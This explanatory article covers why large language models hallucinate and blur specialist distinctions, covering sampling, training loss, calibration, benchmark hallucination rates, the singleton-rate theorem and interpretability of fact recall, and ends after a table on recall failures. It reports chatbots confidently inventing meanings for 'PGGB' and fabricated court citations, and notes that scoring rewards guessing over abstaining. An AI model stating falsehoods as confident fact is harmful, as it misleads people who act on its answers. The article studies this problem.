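# Why Large Language Models State Falsehoods Confidently and Blur Distinctions Between Fields

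## What a language model does when it answers

A large language model predicts which piece of text comes next. It is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. They make two kinds of error that readers can easily miss. They state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and they blur distinctions that specialists make, such as the one between a word's technical and everyday meanings.

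Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, describe three chatbots confidently stating falsehoods. On 11 November 2025 the researchers asked each one what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT (GPT-5) offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. A diagram in the paper includes one possible answer that does fit, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots declined to answer or asked where the letters came from. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Lecture 9*, their notes on a talk by Kalai at MIT, record different errors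 from the older Claude Sonnet 4: the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist.

### One answer, token by token

Before the network processes a question, software cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. This is one reason models have had trouble counting letters. Most English words are a single token, while words in other languages often take more. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

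The network takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A random number then picks one token according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. Suppose it picks "all". The program adds "all" to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

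$$p(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given". After "So long and thanks for", the continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

Developers can adjust the probabilities before the draw. The network's raw output is a score $z$ for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

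$$P_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 2. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the 40 most probable or by setting a minimum probability.

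*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller, 2026) reports a test of several minimum probabilities on a small Llama 3 model. The model was asked which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig, which is the Oker. With no minimum, it misspelled the name as "Ocker". With a minimum of 6%, it named the Oste, a different river. With 15%, it named the Oder, then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. Fingscheidt and his colleagues interpret that last answer as a trend towards truthfulness, since the model contradicted its own error. But one question to one small model is weak evidence, and the answer given with no minimum was arguably the closest. Raising the minimum can remove improbable tokens, but it cannot add knowledge that the network lacks.

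An invented example makes the same point with numbers. Take two unfinished sentences, "The capital of France is" and "Ilse Varnholt was born on". Ilse Varnholt is a made-up person, and we can suppose that her birthday appears nowhere in the training data. The model might give these probabilities for the next token:

| | "The capital of France is" | "Ilse Varnholt was born on" |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | Paris, 0.97 | March, 0.10 |
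| Second | a, 0.01 | May, 0.09 |
| Third | located, 0.01 | July, 0.09 |
| All others together | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The model will nearly always draw "Paris" for the capital. For the birthday, it will draw some month, then a day from another spread-out set of probabilities, and then a full stop. If "March" has a probability of 0.10 and "14" has a probability of 0.03 after "March", the date March 14 has a probability of 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.3%. The reader sees "The capital of France is Paris." and "Ilse Varnholt was born on March 14." Both sentences are equally fluent because the model has learned the form of each equally thoroughly. Their probabilities differ, but a chat window does not normally display them.

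Always taking the most probable token would not help. The model would answer "March" every time, and if its probabilities were realistic, it would get the month wrong for nine out of ten such people. Random draws make it easier to notice that the answer is unreliable, because a second attempt will probably give a different date. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a chatbot gives three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

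### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, trillions of tokens for a large model, and at each position assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's numbers to give that token a higher probability in future. Training lowers the loss, here the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

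$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.97 adds 0.03 to the sum, and one it gave 0.10 adds 2.3. The formula doesn't include truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one of the same length. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe next-word prediction as optimizing plausibility rather than correctness.

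Producing plausible text still takes a lot of knowledge. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model has to associate *A Room of One's Own* with Virginia Woolf to predict how the sentence "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" continues. They also point out that a model trained on text that often includes "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors with men. A model learns to answer questions the same way, because its training data contain many questions followed by answers. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is probable after "Charles".

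The loss also explains why the model spreads its probability across months in the birthday example. Suppose all 12 months are equally likely. A model that gives each month one twelfth has an average loss of about 2.5. A model that puts 0.9 on March and shares out the rest equally has an average loss of about 4.3, because its loss is high in the eleven cases out of twelve when the answer is another month. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread. But the probabilities must add up to one, and in ordinary text the words "was born on" usually come before a date, so a model can give every month the same probability and still be nearly certain to write one.

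Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training changes this, usually beginning with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* includes the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model could simply supply the name, but Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, wrote a complete sentence about George W. Bush and then gave the dates of his two terms.

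Reinforcement learning moves training further from the original task. The model writes whole answers, people or programs score them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. In their Boston University course slides, *Post-training*, Mueller and Gao (2026) describe this as learning from experience rather than by copying training data.

"Next-token predictor" only partly describes today's assistants. They still produce a probability for each possible token, draw one and repeat. But the probabilities now reflect which answers earned high scores in training, as well as what would come next in ordinary text, and many scoring schemes reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance. Developers also steer answers by adding instructions to the input. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin show that a question about the capital of France can reach the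 model preceded by an instruction the user never typed, which tells it to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and answer concisely and correctly.

### Hallucination and flattening

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Researchers disagree about what it has to conflict with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

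Many researchers use the word factuality for agreement with the world, and faithfulness for agreement with a supplied text. Huang and colleagues proposed this distinction for large language models in 2024, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature makes a factuality error, since Jon Fosse won it. One answer can make both kinds of error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary which claims that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019.

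Liu and colleagues want every test of hallucination to specify which reference is used to decide what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two sources conflict. An answer contains a hallucination if any of its claims is false according to that reference. Claims that can't be checked against the reference count as unknown, not as hallucinations.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), defines hallucination more narrowly, separating it from factual error and checking some answers against the model's training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The distinction helps developers find the cause of an error, since bad data and invention need different fixes. For someone who asks a factual question and acts on the answer, a false statement matters whether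 or not it counts as a hallucination.

Flattening is a different error, in which a model merges things that a field keeps apart or drops the conditions under which a claim holds. For example, a "significant" effect in everyday speech is a large or important one. In statistics, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would be rare, by convention less than 5% likely, if there were no real effect. A statistically significant effect can therefore be small. In a trial with 20,000 patients, a drop in blood pressure of 0.5 mmHg can be statistically significant, although no patient would notice it. A model flattens the two meanings if it is given the phrase "significantly lowered blood pressure" and generates advice that a patient should expect a marked improvement.

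Dropped conditions can be just as hard to spot. "Water boils at 100 °C" is correct at sea-level pressure but wrong on a high mountain. A flattened answer may use only real terms and findings, so checks designed to catch invented facts can miss it. For example, someone who checks that a trial exists and that its result was "significant" will find nothing wrong.

### Calibration, abstention and the hallucination rate

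Calibration is how closely probabilities match how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other forecasts. For a language model, the probability may be the one that the network assigns to a token or a confidence expressed in the model's answer, such as "I am 90% sure", and these two may differ.

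A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If it gives each of 365 birthdays a probability of 1/365, and each is correct that often, it is perfectly calibrated even though nearly every date it writes is false. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce at least a weak form of calibration. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts whose probabilities exceed some threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss. A network flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore learn to make it. This form of calibration is weak because it concerns only a single threshold, and a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it.

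Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. Graders need rules for recognising it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions, sorts answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a reliable source, the answer counts as not attempted.

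A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a total, and it depends heavily on which total is used. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and answers 800 correctly, answers 150 wrongly, and abstains on 50. Over all questions, its hallucination rate is 150/1,000, or 15%. Over the 200 questions it did not answer correctly, the rate is 150/200, or 75%. Jackson and colleagues use this smaller divisor and also count partially correct answers in it. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another benchmark, excludes abstentions from the divisor for one of its two rates, which here would give 150/950, or about 16%.

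The choice can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. The table shows the rates calculated from these figures beside those of the invented model. Only the arithmetic is comparable, because the invented model faced no particular set of questions.

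| Wrong answers divided by | Invented model | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 15% | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions attempted | 15.8% | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75% | 24.8% | 96.7% |

The invented model has a lower broad rate than GPT-5-mini, meaning that it gives wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions. Its narrow rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, is three times as high. A user can use the broad rate to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer on that set of questions, and this rate falls as a model learns more facts.

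The gap is just as wide for the strongest current models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, the top model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. A version of Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest narrow rate, at 4%, but the third lowest, at 8%, is that of LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion adjustable numbers. A low narrow rate does not show that a model knows a lot, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, and Jackson and colleagues observed when they introduced the benchmark that this score would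 have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

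## Why facts seen rarely in training are guessed

Ilse Varnholt's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, so a base model can only guess it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how often a model should be expected to guess about real facts, even if all its training data were true. The rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the data.

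Kalai and Vempala's argument covers what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle, such as a named person's birthday or what that person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model trained on a million posts about lunch still has no basis for stating what the next person ate. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model can learn how to compare numbers and apply the method to pairs that weren't in its training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

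The original proof assumed a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains. Kalai, Vempala and two other researchers later extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain, first in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* and then in the *Nature* paper. They also derived the result from a more general one about all errors.

### Writing and classifying

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so a program can use it to sort statements, labelling a statement valid if its probability exceeds some cut-off and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved the general result that a calibrated model which mislabels many statements this way must also generate many invalid ones.

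Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with sizes $|V|$ and $|E|$. For a question about one person's birthday, $E$ contains the 364 wrong dates, and $V$ contains the right date and "I don't know". The training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which assigns zero probability to errors. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate $\text{err}$ is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ assigns to $E$.

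The sorting test, called Is-It-Valid, is half valid texts drawn from $p$ and half errors drawn evenly from $E$. The program labels a text valid if $\hat{p}$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of wrong labels is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and the theorem is:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the miscalibration at the cut-off, which is the gap between the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to the texts labelled valid and the total that $p$ gives them. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, for the reason given earlier. Anyone with samples of the training text and of the model's own writing can estimate it by comparing how often texts from each set exceed the cut-off.

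The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. Half of the test is divided equally among the $|E|$ errors, so labeling one of them valid adds $1/(2|E|)$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The program labels an error valid only when the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, and the error adds that probability to $\text{err}$. Mistakes of this kind therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

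Now suppose the program labels some valid texts as errors. These texts all lie in the region at or below the cut-off. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the total probability that $p$ gives to that region is twice the share of such mistakes. The model gives the region the same total probability, to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, since there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must belong to errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

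To apply the theorem to the birthday question, suppose the training text always answers such questions with a date and the model has learned nothing about this person. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the program labels every date an error. The only date it mislabels is the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No text has a probability above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.45%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%. The table compares this model with two others on the same question.

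| Model | $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses over 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 99.45% | 99.73% |
| Gives the right date 99% of the time | 0 | 0.01 | below zero | 1% |
| Always abstains | 0.5 | 1 | below zero | 0% |

A lower bound on the error rate is uninformative when it falls below zero, because an error rate can't be negative. A model that always abstains is as bad at telling correct dates from incorrect ones as a model that guesses, but it makes no errors because it never writes a date. This makes it as badly calibrated as a model can be, since the training text always gives a date.

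### Facts that appear once

To turn this into a forecast for a whole body of text, Kalai and colleagues needed to know how often a fact will come up that is missing from a model's training data. They used an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%. This works because any of the 1,000 birds could have been recorded last, and that bird would have been a new species only if no other bird on the list matched it, which is true of 50 birds. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass.

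The singleton rate applies the same estimate to facts. It is the share of mentions in the training data whose fact appears only once. Suppose the data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 for people who are mentioned once and 800 for 40 celebrities. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The theorem implies that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

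An ideal learner could memorise every birthday it had seen, including the 200 it had seen only once, so its mistakes would all concern people missing from the data. The singletons only indicate how many such people to expect.

In full, if $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $N$ the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

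Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and the formula uses the smallest such number across all questions. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless.

Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement, and it relies on the answers being random. If a question never came up in training, its correct answer can be treated as if it were drawn after training finished. No classifier can then beat chance on that question, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the general theorem cancels the half. The supplement also describes a learner that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen and, for any other question, guesses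 evenly among the possible answers. In the case with 100 million examples, it would err at most about 20.1% of the time.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does and guesses the rest of the time. It should abstain every time it is asked for a birthday it has not seen, but imitation teaches this only if the text abstains on exactly the questions the model cannot answer.

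Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once in training data, although one might object that hardly anything is that rare on the whole web. They point out that developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data, and that minutes of public meetings and similar posts contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They add that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

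Their assumptions are a more serious limit. The original version assumes that documents are independent samples from a world that never changes, that each contains at most one fact, that all of those facts are true, and that every statement absent from the data is equally likely to be true. Real training text contains errors, which should make false statements more common, but also patterns, which should make them less common. For example, a model could correctly guess the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day, and Kalai and Vempala accept that their bound weakens if there are many such people.

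### Tests with controlled data

The theorem is hard to check on a commercial chatbot because each fact can be worded in too many ways. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built small models and controlled their training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on entries from the film database IMDb. Each entry listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model hallucinates when it combines real items falsely, for example by naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*.

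Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often entries recurred among 10,000 training examples. As the singleton rate rose, the share of generated entries that were false rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it from the singleton rate, so the 50% figure is consistent with the theorem.

They then trained four small language models further on 10,000 invented biographies, and fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also tested the role of calibration by repeating some of the examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, though it would have kept improving without the repetition.

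The two GPT-2 models are closer in design to today's chatbots, which also write text from left to right. Repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%, and only when it came early in training. Late repetition made them hallucinate more.

These results support the claim that models hallucinate more when more of the facts in their training data are singletons, but they do not establish how much more for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. The test was also not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for *PNAS*.

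### Frequency and accuracy in larger models

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the real training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The language model BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 such documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

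The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many such documents, which suggests that the documents were responsible for the higher accuracy. Their document counts are rough, however, because only a third of the 300 documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

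The theorem concerns facts that a model has never seen, but these results show that a model can still get a fact wrong after seeing it ten times. BLOOM needed thousands of examples to answer just over half of the questions correctly, whereas an ideal learner needs only one.

Small base models still do badly on PopQA (Mallen and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions about subjects that range from popular to obscure. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 13% for Qwen3-4B, 16% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Llama3-8B. When a program listed several of each model's most probable answers, the correct answer was on the list for 32%, 37% and 49% of the questions, roughly twice as often as it came first. In many cases, then, the model had learned something about the fact but gave a wrong answer a higher probability. *PretrainRL* attributes this to competition from more common facts.

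Larger models have become much better at answering questions about rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on such questions, which now looks far too pessimistic. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. A version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters failed on 81% of them, and one with 397 billion failed on 8.5%. The three best models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed on 2–3%.

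But these questions had more than one documented answer, and the best models gave every answer only about half the time. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, one source gives 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. A model that offers only one date hides the disagreement, which is a form of flattening. Models tended to give every answer when the less common one appeared in more documents. The test probably understates how hard rare facts are for models, because each answer also had to appear in an authoritative source such as Wikipedia, which favors well-known facts like Mother Teresa's birthday.

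How often a fact appears in training may affect how easily a model can recall it, as well as whether the model has stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the original article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of them.

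In leading models, the share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but the share the models could recall often differed by more than 25 points. This changes the explanation for many errors about rare facts, but it does not refute the singleton theorem. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and its facts are probably not singletons. The theorem applies to facts that no training document contains, which a model cannot recall however it is asked.

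*LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of tools for tracing facts through pretraining, found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. When a fact first appears in training may also matter, and so may the words that documents use for the people and things involved.

### Why models invent references

Invented references to books and articles were among the best-known early hallucinations. One court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited cases a chatbot had made up. The theorem gives no reason to expect many such errors, because references should have a low singleton rate. Publishing is meant to make work known, so a published title tends to appear on its author's web page and CV, in library indexes and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala point out that even papers nobody cites tend to appear more than once.

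Kalai and colleagues answer that the singleton rate sets a minimum error rate, and that a model can exceed it if it represents a kind of fact poorly. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Take the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts the word after "of" from "out of" alone. "She" and "He" are too far back to affect the prediction, so it is the same for both sentences.

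They make this precise for questions with exactly one right answer among at least $C$ choices:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type can reach. The example has two choices, "her mind" and "his mind", and no trigram model can sort them better than chance, so $\text{opt}$ is 1/2. The error rate is therefore at least 1/2 when both sentences are equally common, no matter how often they appear in the training data.

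A modern network can keep track of "She" and "He", but it may still store references poorly. A database filled from the same training text would return each title exactly, whereas a network has to fit titles, authors and years into the same parameters as everything else it has learned. Kalai and Vempala suggest that it may run out of capacity even if it has far more parameters than there are articles.

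Two findings fit the explanation that models represent these facts poorly. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark that separates popular subjects from obscure ones, GPT-4 correctly answered only 16% of questions about even the most popular subjects in the academic category. Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall facts they have stored. But poor representation explains errors only after the event, because Kalai and colleagues offer no way to calculate in advance how poorly a network will represent references. The singleton rate allows such a calculation for unseen birthdays. It can therefore identify some of the facts that a base model will get wrong, but the model may also make errors on kinds of facts with a low singleton rate.

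### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate. They treated truth as a function that assigns one correct output to each possible input. Using a standard argument from the theory of computation, they showed that for any model a computer can run, there is some such function that the model gets wrong. The proof doesn't show how often the errors would occur on questions people actually ask. In this setting, answering "I don't know" is also an error unless the function gives that as the correct output.

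According to OpenAI's preprint, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The preprint describes a system that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. This system never hallucinates, which the theorem allows because the system is badly calibrated, like the last model in the birthday table. Saying "I don't know" also avoids errors on questions that are too hard for any computer, such as what an encrypted message says when nobody has the key. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against concluding from their original bound that hallucination was inevitable.

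The two sides disagree largely because they count different things as failures. Xu and colleagues are right that some failures will remain if a model has to answer every question correctly. The reply to them holds if a failure means a confident falsehood, because a model can avoid those by abstaining. Whether developers' scoring rewards abstention is a separate question.

However, the list and calculator never err because they can produce only a narrow range of answers, and people want models to write new sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied an abstract version of this problem, in which a generator receives examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new members of the set without feedback on its mistakes.

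Suppose the examples are 12, 24 and 36, and the hidden set contains all the multiples of some number. That number could be 12, but it could also be 6, 4 or 3. A cautious player names only multiples of 12, such as 48, 60 and 72. These are valid in every case, but the player misses most of the set if the number is 3. A bolder player says 15, which is valid if the number is 3 but wrong if it is 12. A few more examples would settle this case, but for some collections of sets, no number of examples is enough.

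Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, recount that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved a generator can eventually produce only valid new strings, even when it can never identify which set of strings is the valid one. However, according to OpenAI's preprint, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones, a failure called mode collapse.

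Das and Srivastava reach a similar conclusion within Kalai and Vempala's own framework. They found that a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. Hallucination depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Because the training data are all true, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, but if it does, it will hallucinate with high probability, and more training data alone cannot prevent this. The result does not rule out the calculator, because the framework excludes facts that follow from rules. It assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so a model has no way to make an educated guess.

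Scientists make educated guesses all the time. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore changed that assumption. They suppose that the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling whether they are true. If a model proposes such statements, and $\gamma$ is the average probability that a proposal is true, then:

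$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The model produces one discovery for each hallucination when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and one for every four hallucinations when $\gamma$ is 0.2. A laboratory that can test each proposal might gladly accept four failures for one new material, but someone who asks for a date of birth and cannot check the answer would not accept that ratio.

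In this theory, singletons raise the limit on discoveries as well as the number of errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on data with different singleton rates. The two tasks were to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. In both tasks and both model families, training data with more singletons led to more discoveries. The effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated.

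## How a model recalls a fact and judges whether it knows it

Interpretability researchers study why a model gets a fact wrong by recording its internal values while it processes a question, then changing some of them to see how the answer changes. They have found that one process retrieves the fact, while another responds to how familiar the subject is and affects whether an assistant answers at all. The two processes don't always match, so a model can state a falsehood confidently when the subject is familiar but the fact is missing.

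### From question to answer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term $a$ brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward term $m$ works on one position at a time and combines the outputs of thousands of simple units called neurons. Activations are the values a network computes for a particular text. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last position, so any information it retrieves about the subject must reach that position.

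In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), recall facts. They gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it could complete correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which is completed by "Apple".

The early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector for its last token. When the researchers translated these vectors into the tokens they most resembled, the tokens for Iron Man in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. At this point the vector contains many attributes of the subject, but the network has not yet selected one.

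The last position first receives the relation, which is ownership in the example. In later layers, attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues tested this order by blocking attention for a few layers at a time. When they cut the last position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35–45%. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions, so some correct answers must come about in another way.

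In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers from three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They counted an error as a gathering failure if the right answer never ranked among the top 1% of tokens in the feed-forward output for the subject. If it ranked that high in at least one layer, they counted the error as an extraction failure, since a later layer must have failed to select it.

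| Model | Questions answered correctly | Gathering failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

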